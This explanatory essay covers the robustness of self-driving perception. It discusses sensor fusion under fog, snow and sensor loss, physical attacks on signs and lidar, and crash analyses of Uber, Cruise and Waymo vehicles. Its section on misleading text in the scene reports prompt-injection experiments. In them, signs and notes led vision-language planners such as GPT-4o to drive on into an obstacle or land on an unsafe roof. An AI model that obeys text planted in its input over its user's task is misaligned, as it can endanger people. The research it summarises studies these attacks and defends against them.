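Suppose a detector makes five reports of pedestrians in a scene that contains four. From most to least confident, the reports are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of reports so far that are right. It is 100% when the detector finds the first and second pedestrians, and 75% when it finds the third, because three of its four reports are then right. It never finds the fourth, which scores 0. The average precision is the mean of these four figures, 69%. Averaging this over all categories of object gives the mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100.

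False detections and misplaced detections lower a detector's mAP, as missed objects do, so a detector with an mAP of 60 does not necessarily miss 40% of objects. Missing a car far off to the side also lowers the score as much as missing one straight ahead, so nobody can convert mAP into a crash rate.

Severity levels are arbitrary unless they are tied to physical quantities, as they are in *MultiCorrupt*, a similar benchmark (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its thickest fog limits visibility to about 50 metres, and its heaviest snow falls at about 70 millimetres an hour. The benchmark also divides each detector's score on corrupted data by its score on clean data to measure the share of accuracy it keeps.

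### Fog, snow, glare and darkness

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares detectors that use cameras, lidar or both on the nuScenes recordings. The table gives the mAP of DETR3D (cameras only), CenterPoint (lidar only) and BEVFusion-MIT (both).

| Condition (level 5 is the most severe) | Camera only | Lidar only | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
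| Clean data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Glare, level 5 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Snow, level 3 | 3.1 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Snow, level 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| No camera data | 0.0 | unaffected | 56.2 |
| No lidar data | unaffected | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion helps most at night. Darkness makes the camera-only detector, DETR3D, almost useless but doesn't affect lidar, so the fused detector loses only about 5 points. In the worst fog, the fused detector keeps 75% of its clean score, compared with 62% for lidar alone and 50% for cameras alone. DETR3D is research software unrelated to Tesla's, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well a Tesla detects objects.

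In heavy snow, the fused detector does worse than lidar alone. The simulated snow degrades the camera images and adds false points to the lidar data, so neither sensor can make up for the other. Dong and colleagues found the same effect, but larger, in fog on the KITTI recordings. A fused detector fell from 86 to 45 on their score for cars, while a lidar-only detector fell only from 84 to 79. The foggy images apparently lowered the fused detector's score. When they added noise to both the lidar and camera data, the fused detector was again less accurate than detectors with no camera. This resembles the earlier calculation in which software kept its clear-weather weights in fog.

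The exact scores depend heavily on how each team simulates the weather. CenterPoint scores similarly on clean data in both studies, but in simulated snow, averaged over the five levels, it scores 28 in Zhang and colleagues' study and 56 in Dong and colleagues'. Glare lowers DETR3D's average from 34 to 26 in the newer study but has almost no effect in the older one. Dong and colleagues checked their simulated weather against real recordings and found the results consistent, but two snow simulations that produce scores differing by a factor of two can't both be close to real snow. The more dependable finding is that snow ruins camera-only detection in both studies, even when it is mild enough to leave lidar largely intact.

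### When one sensor goes missing

Without its cameras, the fused detector scores 56.2, almost the same as the detector that never had cameras. Without lidar, it scores 0.0, even though its cameras still work. A camera-only detector that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison scores 32.6 on the same scenes. A car that loses its lidar is therefore worse off with this fused detector than with the camera-only one.

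All seven ordinary fused detectors that Zhang and colleagues list score 0.1 or less without lidar, so BEVFusion-MIT's result is not unusual. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) had already reported that most fusion methods tended to fail when something disrupted the lidar.

Lidar measures distance directly, so a network that always receives both lidar data and camera images during training learns to rely on lidar for position and to use the images mostly for extra detail. When the lidar data are missing, the combined input is unlike anything in the training examples, and the software can no longer locate the objects the cameras show.

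Partial loss of sensor data may be more dangerous than total loss, which a car can at least detect easily because the data stop arriving. When Zhang and colleagues left the lidar with only part of its usual field of view, BEVFusion-MIT scored 20.2, still well below the 32.6 for cameras alone. It scored higher, 41.2, when the lidar scanned the whole scene with four laser beams instead of the usual 32.

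Some designs avoid the collapse. CMT, whose designers trained it with one sensor missing at random, scores 37.8 without lidar and 61.0 without cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues also found it the most robust of the five detectors they tested. SparseFusion came second. It processes camera and lidar data in largely separate branches, which limits how far a fault in one can spread, but it is still among the seven detectors that collapse without lidar. MultiCorrupt could not reveal this weakness because it deletes up to 90% of the lidar points but never all of them.

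Withholding sensors during training can lower a system's score on clean data. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the existing BEVFusion-MIT design, its clean-data score dropped from 66.9 to 56.1, and it still scored only 12.1 without lidar. They then built a version with a separate camera pathway, trained that pathway without any lidar, and joined it to the rest. This version scored 68.3 on clean data and 32.8 without lidar, and took almost no extra time to run. When they never withheld lidar while training the joined system, it scored only 5.2 without lidar. As with the kart that kept falling off the track, the software coped with a failure only after people had included that failure in its training. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) has the same goal but uses a single shared branch for both sensors.

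These are all research detectors. No public data shows how the software in a commercial robotaxi would score on the same tests. A robotaxi can also stop if it detects that its lidar has failed.

### Sensors that disagree about where things are

Fusion also creates an error that no single sensor can have. To combine a camera image with lidar points, the software must know the exact position and angle of the camera relative to the lidar. If a bump turns the camera by 1 degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side of its lidar points. At 3 degrees, the largest error in MultiCorrupt, the gap is 2.6 metres, which is enough for the software to match the image of a cyclist to the lidar points of a parked car.

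On the KITTI recordings, misalignment cut the score of the better of Dong and colleagues' fused detectors from 86 to 43. On nuScenes, misalignment made almost no difference to BEVFusion, but out-of-date data from one sensor lowered its score from 68 to 49. The effect of misalignment thus depends on the design and the data. Misalignment does occur in practice, and the team behind one large driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day.

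The most damaging corruption in the nuScenes tests was an error in the measurement of the car's own movement. The car moves while its lidar completes a scan, so the software shifts the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. Small random errors in that shift lowered CenterPoint's score from 59 to 11. TransFusion fell from 66 to 9 even though it also uses cameras, because it depends on lidar to propose where objects might be. FUTR3D, which relies more on images, fell from 64 to 32, but it lost more than TransFusion when the researchers added noise to the images.

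More sensors also mean more parts that can break. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of n sensors has failed as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that each one fails. For ten sensors with a 1% chance of failure each, that is 9.6%. Whether extra sensors make a car safer therefore depends on how well it drives with one broken.

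### How correction leaves an opening for deception

Unlike fog or a sensor fault, an adversary can look for the case that does the most harm. Multiplying two sensors' miss rates, even with an allowance for shared causes, therefore doesn't show how often both will miss an object designed to evade them.

A sensor whose data can correct a system's errors also gives an adversary a way to mislead the system. A Kalman filter that ignored position fixes would be unaffected by false ones, but it would also lose the corrections from true ones. An adversary cannot deceive a text-only model through a camera, but can still deceive it in writing.

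The practical defence is to compare each measurement with something the adversary doesn't control, such as a second sensor, a stored map or the system's own recent measurements. The experiments below differ mainly in how many of these checks the target system had.

### Altered signs and projected images

Sign-recognition software learns which pixel patterns go with each sign, and these may differ from the patterns people use. Researchers can therefore design stickers that look like dirt or graffiti to a driver but stop the software from recognising a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

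Projected images can fool a camera-based system because a camera records much the same light from a road sign as from a good picture of one. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which tested false lane lines projected onto a track, points out that such features are plausible and exploit what the software is meant to do. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarizes a Wired article reporting that an image shown for 0.42 seconds was enough to affect a Tesla, and one shown for 0.125 seconds was enough for a system from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an experiment in which a speed-limit sign was hidden in a printed lottery advertisement on the back of a car, and a Mobileye unit in a second car read it as a real sign.

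Lidar is a good check against images of pedestrians projected onto the road, because those images have no height. It helps less with a sign in an advertisement on the back of a vehicle, because the advertisement is on a real surface.

These demonstrations each involved one or two systems. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined how well such results carry over to cars that people buy. They tested four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands against three published methods for hiding signs. For each combination of car, sign and method, they drove the car past the altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

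Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of a single model, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for signs tested on software they were not designed for.

Wang and colleagues think that one major reason is memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If the car has five independent chances to recognise the sign, and the attack blocks each one half the time, it hides the sign throughout in only 0.5^5, or about 3%, of approaches.

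The same memory makes it easier to fool the car with a false sign, because one mistaken recognition is enough. With the same numbers, the car would register a false sign in 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, of approaches. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to results from one published method on academic software. They estimated success rates of 12% for hiding a stop sign and 64% for faking one, even when the attacker had designed the pattern for different software. They did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

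Memory can't be the whole explanation for the cars' resistance, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the only model fooled had it. The cars probably also resisted because Wang and colleagues designed the stickers using public software, as the carmakers' own is secret. A pattern that exploits the quirks of one network may not work on another. They also had to rebuild the three methods themselves because the original code was not available.

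The tests covered only the function that recognises signs for the driver. A robotaxi with a detailed map might already have the stop sign on record, and could then compare that record with what its camera detects.

### False lidar returns

Light from another source can interfere with a lidar's timing and make it detect an object that isn't there or miss one that is. For years, demonstrations of this were easy to dismiss because the target was stationary or moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour, and the equipment was within 15 metres of it.

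Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, removed most of those limits. From up to 110 metres away, they hid objects from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. They succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance at that speed. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the usual methods of inserting false objects, but Sato and colleagues could still hide real objects from these lidars.

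Sato and colleagues also tested a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect a car-sized object in its path and hit it. That test is closer to a real crash, but they ran it at 5 kilometres an hour, at night and on a private road. They also used academic driving software, so the test doesn't show that a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor would fail the same way.

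False returns can also corrupt the car's estimate of its own position. In the *SLAMSpoof* (2025) experiments, false returns pulled a moving vehicle off its planned path with each of three common positioning methods. The vehicle was relying on lidar to correct its drift, as the Kalman filter relies on position fixes. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that an attacker may not need a light source, because ordinary mirrors can add objects to lidar data or remove them.

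A camera could expose many of these tricks, but only if the fusion software gives it enough weight. The review *SoK* (2025), which traces how sensor attacks affect driving, shows how a hidden object can lead to a collision, provided that lidar dominates the fusion. Lidar does dominate in the detectors that score zero without it. Designers can't simply make the car discard every lidar object that its cameras fail to confirm, because at night it would discard real ones.

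### Objects that hide from both sensors

Stickers change an object's colours, which lidar barely registers, and false lidar returns leave the camera image mostly unchanged. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered an object's shape to affect both sensors, because shape determines where lidar pulses strike the object and how light and shadow fall on it in an image. They had a computer adjust the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until software combining data from both sensors no longer detected them. To a driver, the cone looks slightly worn or broken.

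In data from 100 real driving scenes, the sensor-fusion software of two open-source driving systems missed the altered objects more than 91% of the time. When the researchers printed the objects, a lidar on a real vehicle missed one in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature street scene, camera and lidar together missed a printed object at 85–90% of positions. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo system hit an altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one.

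This is the clearest case of two sensors failing for a shared reason, and adding a second lidar or camera would not obviously help. But the evidence that such an attack would cause a real crash is weaker. The full-size test on a vehicle involved lidar alone, the test of both sensors was in miniature, and the collisions happened only in simulation. Cao and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the perception software works. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm fooled another about 75% of the time, but the tests on commercial cars give reason to doubt that they would transfer as well to secret software.

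### Misleading text in the scene

Some newer robots decide what to do using a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. Because the model can read, it can treat a sign in view as an instruction rather than as part of the scene, and follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would mislead AI systems and tested them on drones, a driving model and a small robot car. A second vehicle blocked the robot car's path, so the right decision was to stop. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly chose to go on in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead, and 93% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. In a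 flight simulator, a drone that had always landed on a clear roof chose one covered in debris in 92% of runs when a sign there labelled it safe.

In one answer about the robot car, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe and output a command to proceed. The camera had captured the obstacle and the model had identified the danger, so better sensing would not have prevented the mistake.

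Plain notes work less often than signs that researchers have optimised. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, put notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They sent photographs of the scene to three models and recorded the plans, without moving the arm. The notes redirected GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. The models hardly ever followed a note without mentioning it in their reasoning, but they often mentioned a note and carried on with the original task. They differed in how often they noticed the text and in how often they followed it.

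In the physical tests in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text misdirected the model guiding a small vehicle more than 80% of the time, but the rate fell as the distance to the text increased from 1 to 5 metres. Text would have to be larger to misdirect a car on a fast road, because the car would need to read it from much further away. None of these experiments involved a commercial robotaxi, and most used models that are well behind the best of late 2026. However, *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices, including the more recent Gemini 3 Flash, and found that they still had trouble telling text in the surroundings from what the user wanted.

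Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it check its plan in a separate step, and masking the text before the model receives the image. All three made the notes much less effective. But masking or ignoring text may cause trouble in tasks that depend on reading labels or signs, such as driving. In a test on edited street scenes in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model turned right because of an irrelevant advertisement, yet drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A rule against obeying text would have prevented the turn, but it would also have made the model ignore the sign.

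The same researchers instead built a system that checks whether text is relevant and consistent with the rest of the scene. When a sign directed a drone to land on a roof where people were visible, the system compared the sign with the scene and chose another roof. This check works only if the camera can see evidence that contradicts the sign. A driver at a "Road Closed" sign, for example, usually can't see the damage around the bend and has to decide whether to believe the sign.

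## Crashes and near misses in which the hazard was detected

A car can have good sensor data about a hazard and still drive into it. In an analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, engineers split a human driver's reaction into four stages: detecting that something is there, identifying it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Driving software can be divided in a similar way. In detection, the sensors and perception software register an object or surface. In interpretation, the software works out what it is, exactly where it is and where it will go next. In the decision stage, the software chooses what the car should do, often by following rules that engineers wrote long before.

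Sensors contribute mostly to detection. A car that detects a hazard and then fails at a later stage already had at least some of the data it needed to avoid the error. Bystanders can rarely recognise this kind of failure, because a car may hit an object in the same way whether it misjudged the object or never detected it. Investigators need the car's internal records to tell which happened, and companies seldom publish those.

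Detailed records or official filings exist for four events, one involving Uber, one involving Cruise and two involving Waymo. They show how a car can fail even after detecting a hazard, but they are too few to show how often each stage fails. Waymo's low overall crash rate suggests that its cars usually complete every stage successfully.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system that had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman from moment to moment. The system had reported no sensor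 failures.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
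| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated the woman as stationary.

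When a classification lasted a little longer, the software could use some earlier positions, but it combined them with a typical goal for that type of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

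A person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs about three seconds to cross one lane of that road. Over five seconds, the woman's positions would have shown that she was moving steadily toward the car's lane, however the software classified her. A Kalman filter tracking her would have estimated her speed from those positions. Uber's software in effect restarted the filter each time it reclassified her.

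When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m from the point where it hit her. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even with Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up. A correct prediction at that point would have been just early enough for the car to stop in time, and an earlier one would have allowed gentler braking.

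This misinterpretation led to a second failure, in the rules for braking. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then took no action for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the employee time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

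When the second was up, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the car had slowed by 7 metres per second every second from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher, but the delay still prevented much of the braking the car could have done.

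Uber had also disabled the XC90's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be too favourable. They still suggest that a production car with fewer sensors could have done better than Uber's, because it would have used their data sooner.

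The employee was supposed to be the final safeguard, but according to phone records she was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. As in the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, the design relied on a person to correct the software but warned that person only just before impact.

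After the crash, Uber made two software changes that didn't require a better sensor. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, and it allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permit even when braking can't prevent a collision.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She was seriously injured. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so the software apparently worked as Cruise designed it.

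The car had been tracking the woman for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Almost two seconds before that first collision, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a crash. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not whether they might hit each other or where the woman might end up if they did.

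The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when the car was about 6.5 m from the point of impact. The car sent its first braking command with 0.25 seconds left, when the software detected something in the road ahead. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

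Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command sent 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. When the Nissan hit her, 2.1 seconds before that deadline, the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point of its own collision and travelling at 17.6 mph. With a half-second delay and firm braking, it would have stopped in a little over 8 m.

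A human driver might well have missed the deadline. Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that companies often promote their cars as reacting much faster than people. He also argues that the software had several earlier reasons for caution. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She then stopped in a traffic lane, and another car hit her a few feet from the Cruise car.

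The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. A defender of Cruise can fairly say that the human driver caused the emergency and that the software had very little time, but that defence applies only to what happened earlier.

After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the last recorded position of the object the car had hit. Just before impact, the woman was so low and so close that the car's own body blocked the lidar's view of everything but her raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

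After this kind of side impact, the software was meant to pull the car over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its stored map kept the software from recognising this, so the car drove forward to look for an acceptable place to stop.

In Tempe, the software's changing classifications had led to the wrong prediction. In San Francisco, changing classifications did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software was instead wrong about where the woman was.

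Other sensors could have corrected that mistake. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

The car eventually stopped because of feedback from its wheels. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. About four seconds after the car had moved off, the software registered this mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

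Here, contact with the world did correct a robot, and it probably reduced the harm. The correction resembles Harnad's thermostat because it worked even though the software had not recognised that a person was under the car. But the car took another three seconds to stop after registering the malfunction, and it would not have moved off if the software had interpreted the camera images correctly.

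The simplest remedy would have been for the car to stay where it was once it had stopped. Before the collision, a tenth of a second could affect how badly it injured the woman, but after stopping it had no comparable deadline. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman, who writes that sensors and fast reactions "only present the possibility of safety," argues that the car should at least have needed the staff's permission to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit by another vehicle and had then disappeared.

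In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that updated collision software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total when the crash happened. If the true rate was once in 10 million miles, there was a 39% chance of at least one such crash over that distance. If it was once in 100 million miles, the chance was only 5%. The crash therefore makes the more frequent end of Cruise's range more plausible. But driving software may have many defects this rare, in which case an early crash from one of them wouldn't be surprising.

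The update changed only what the car does after a collision. NHTSA was also looking into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians before a collision, following two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. A car that stays put after hitting someone may still fail to anticipate that a pedestrian in the next lane could end up in front of it.

### Waymo on flooded roads, 2026

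On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through, and slowed down but kept driving. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

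Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 of its cars that could drive without a human. It described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road that might be impassable. The recall is unusual because the company itself stated that the car had detected the hazard. *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Waymo has also recalled software because its cars drove past stopped school buses, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall because they entered closed freeway lanes.

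Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle, where the main danger is losing grip, but it doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to float the car or fast enough to push it sideways. Cameras and lidar mostly record the water's surface, while the danger depends on its depth and current. In principle, a stored map that included the height of the road could help the car estimate the depth, if the car could also measure the height of the water's surface.

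The software could have made a better decision even without data on the water's depth. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that the water is impassable. Stopping for shallow water does 1 unit of harm through delay and inconvenience, and driving into impassable water does 1,000. Driving on then does 50 units of harm on average, while stopping does about 1, so driving on can be the wrong choice even when the estimate is accurate. These numbers are invented, but losing a car in a creek is clearly much worse than stopping needlessly.

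The failure therefore seems to have been in the software's decision-making. But Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its filing, so part of the problem may have been interpretation. The software may have lacked a rule telling it to stop, or it may have had one but underestimated how dangerous the water was. These problems would need different repairs.

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, changing their maps and tightening its weather rules to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The filing describes this as an interim remedy and says Waymo was still developing the final one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

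Nine days after that letter, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo had been using National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather. In a statement reported by CarScoops, Waymo said the rain fell so quickly that the car was stuck before any alert came out. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio in late April.

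The interim remedy Waymo described was meant to keep cars away from floods, and the filing mentions no change to what a car does when it reaches one. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* is therefore a little misleading when it describes the Atlanta incident as the failure of a software patch. The incident shows that weather alerts can come too late to protect a car, but not whether Waymo can get its software to stop for water it has detected.

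A passenger in another Atlanta car told AJC (2026), a local news outlet, that the car had a choice of lanes, took the one with more water and got stuck. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. The passenger said she was surprised that the car had not been able to sense the water ahead. The San Antonio filing suggests that the car may have detected the water and driven in anyway, which a passenger would have no way of knowing.

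Waymo told AJC that it would improve its cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods. If the Atlanta cars failed in the same way as the one in San Antonio, better detection alone would not have kept them out of the water.

### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash happened during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

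Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, detection, interpretation and braking all worked once the child came into view. The car only had to recognise quickly that someone was moving into its path, not identify the child's age or destination.

Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, based on a peer-reviewed computer model of how such a driver reacts. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could be important for a child.

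The claim is plausible, because it requires only a small difference in reaction time. If both drivers approach at 17 mph and slow by 7 metres per second every second once they brake, the one who hits the child at 6 mph has to start braking about 0.3 seconds before the one who hits at 14 mph. A computer can easily react that much sooner than a person, who has to notice the child and move a foot to the brake pedal. But Waymo built the model, and its result depends on the assumption about when a human driver would first have noticed the child.

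The comparison also appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed as the Waymo car. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might have been going more slowly. With equally hard braking, a car can stop from 15 mph in less distance than it needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph. So if the child had appeared equally far ahead of a car doing 15 mph, the car would have stopped without touching the child.

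NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, is partly about this earlier decision. The agency opened it on 28 January to examine whether the car drove with appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit. It is also examining what the car did after the impact. The investigation was still open in mid-May 2026, according to The Next Web.

No camera or lidar on the car could have detected the child through the SUV. But the car could detect the SUV, the other children and the crossing guard, all of which made it more likely that a child would run into the road. To use that evidence, the car has to slow down for a pedestrian who may not exist. If no child appears, the car gets no error signal to show whether it was too cautious or too fast, so it can pass many schools too fast before anything in its sensor data shows the mistake.

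## Whether robotaxi fleets correct repeated errors

When a robotaxi drives too fast past a school and nearly hits a child, engineers can change the software in every car the company owns, though this takes weeks. A similar near miss by a human driver usually makes only that driver more careful. Waymo's record of correcting such errors is mixed. Its cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and have done both again after software updates meant to prevent them.

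### From one car's mistake to an update for the fleet

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car out of the way.

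Shared software can spread a new mistake as quickly as a correction. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before August. An update presumably meant to improve the cars' predictions introduced the fault, and Waymo deployed the update broadly in mid-September.

Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring, its own review of how its cars behave on the road. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars were passing buses, found the cause and wrote a software change. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an update that doesn't wait for the next regular release. Waymo tested the update, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, which would limit the damage if the update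 itself contained a fault.

It took eight weeks from the first known case for every car to get the hotfix. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered some 16 million miles in that period. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

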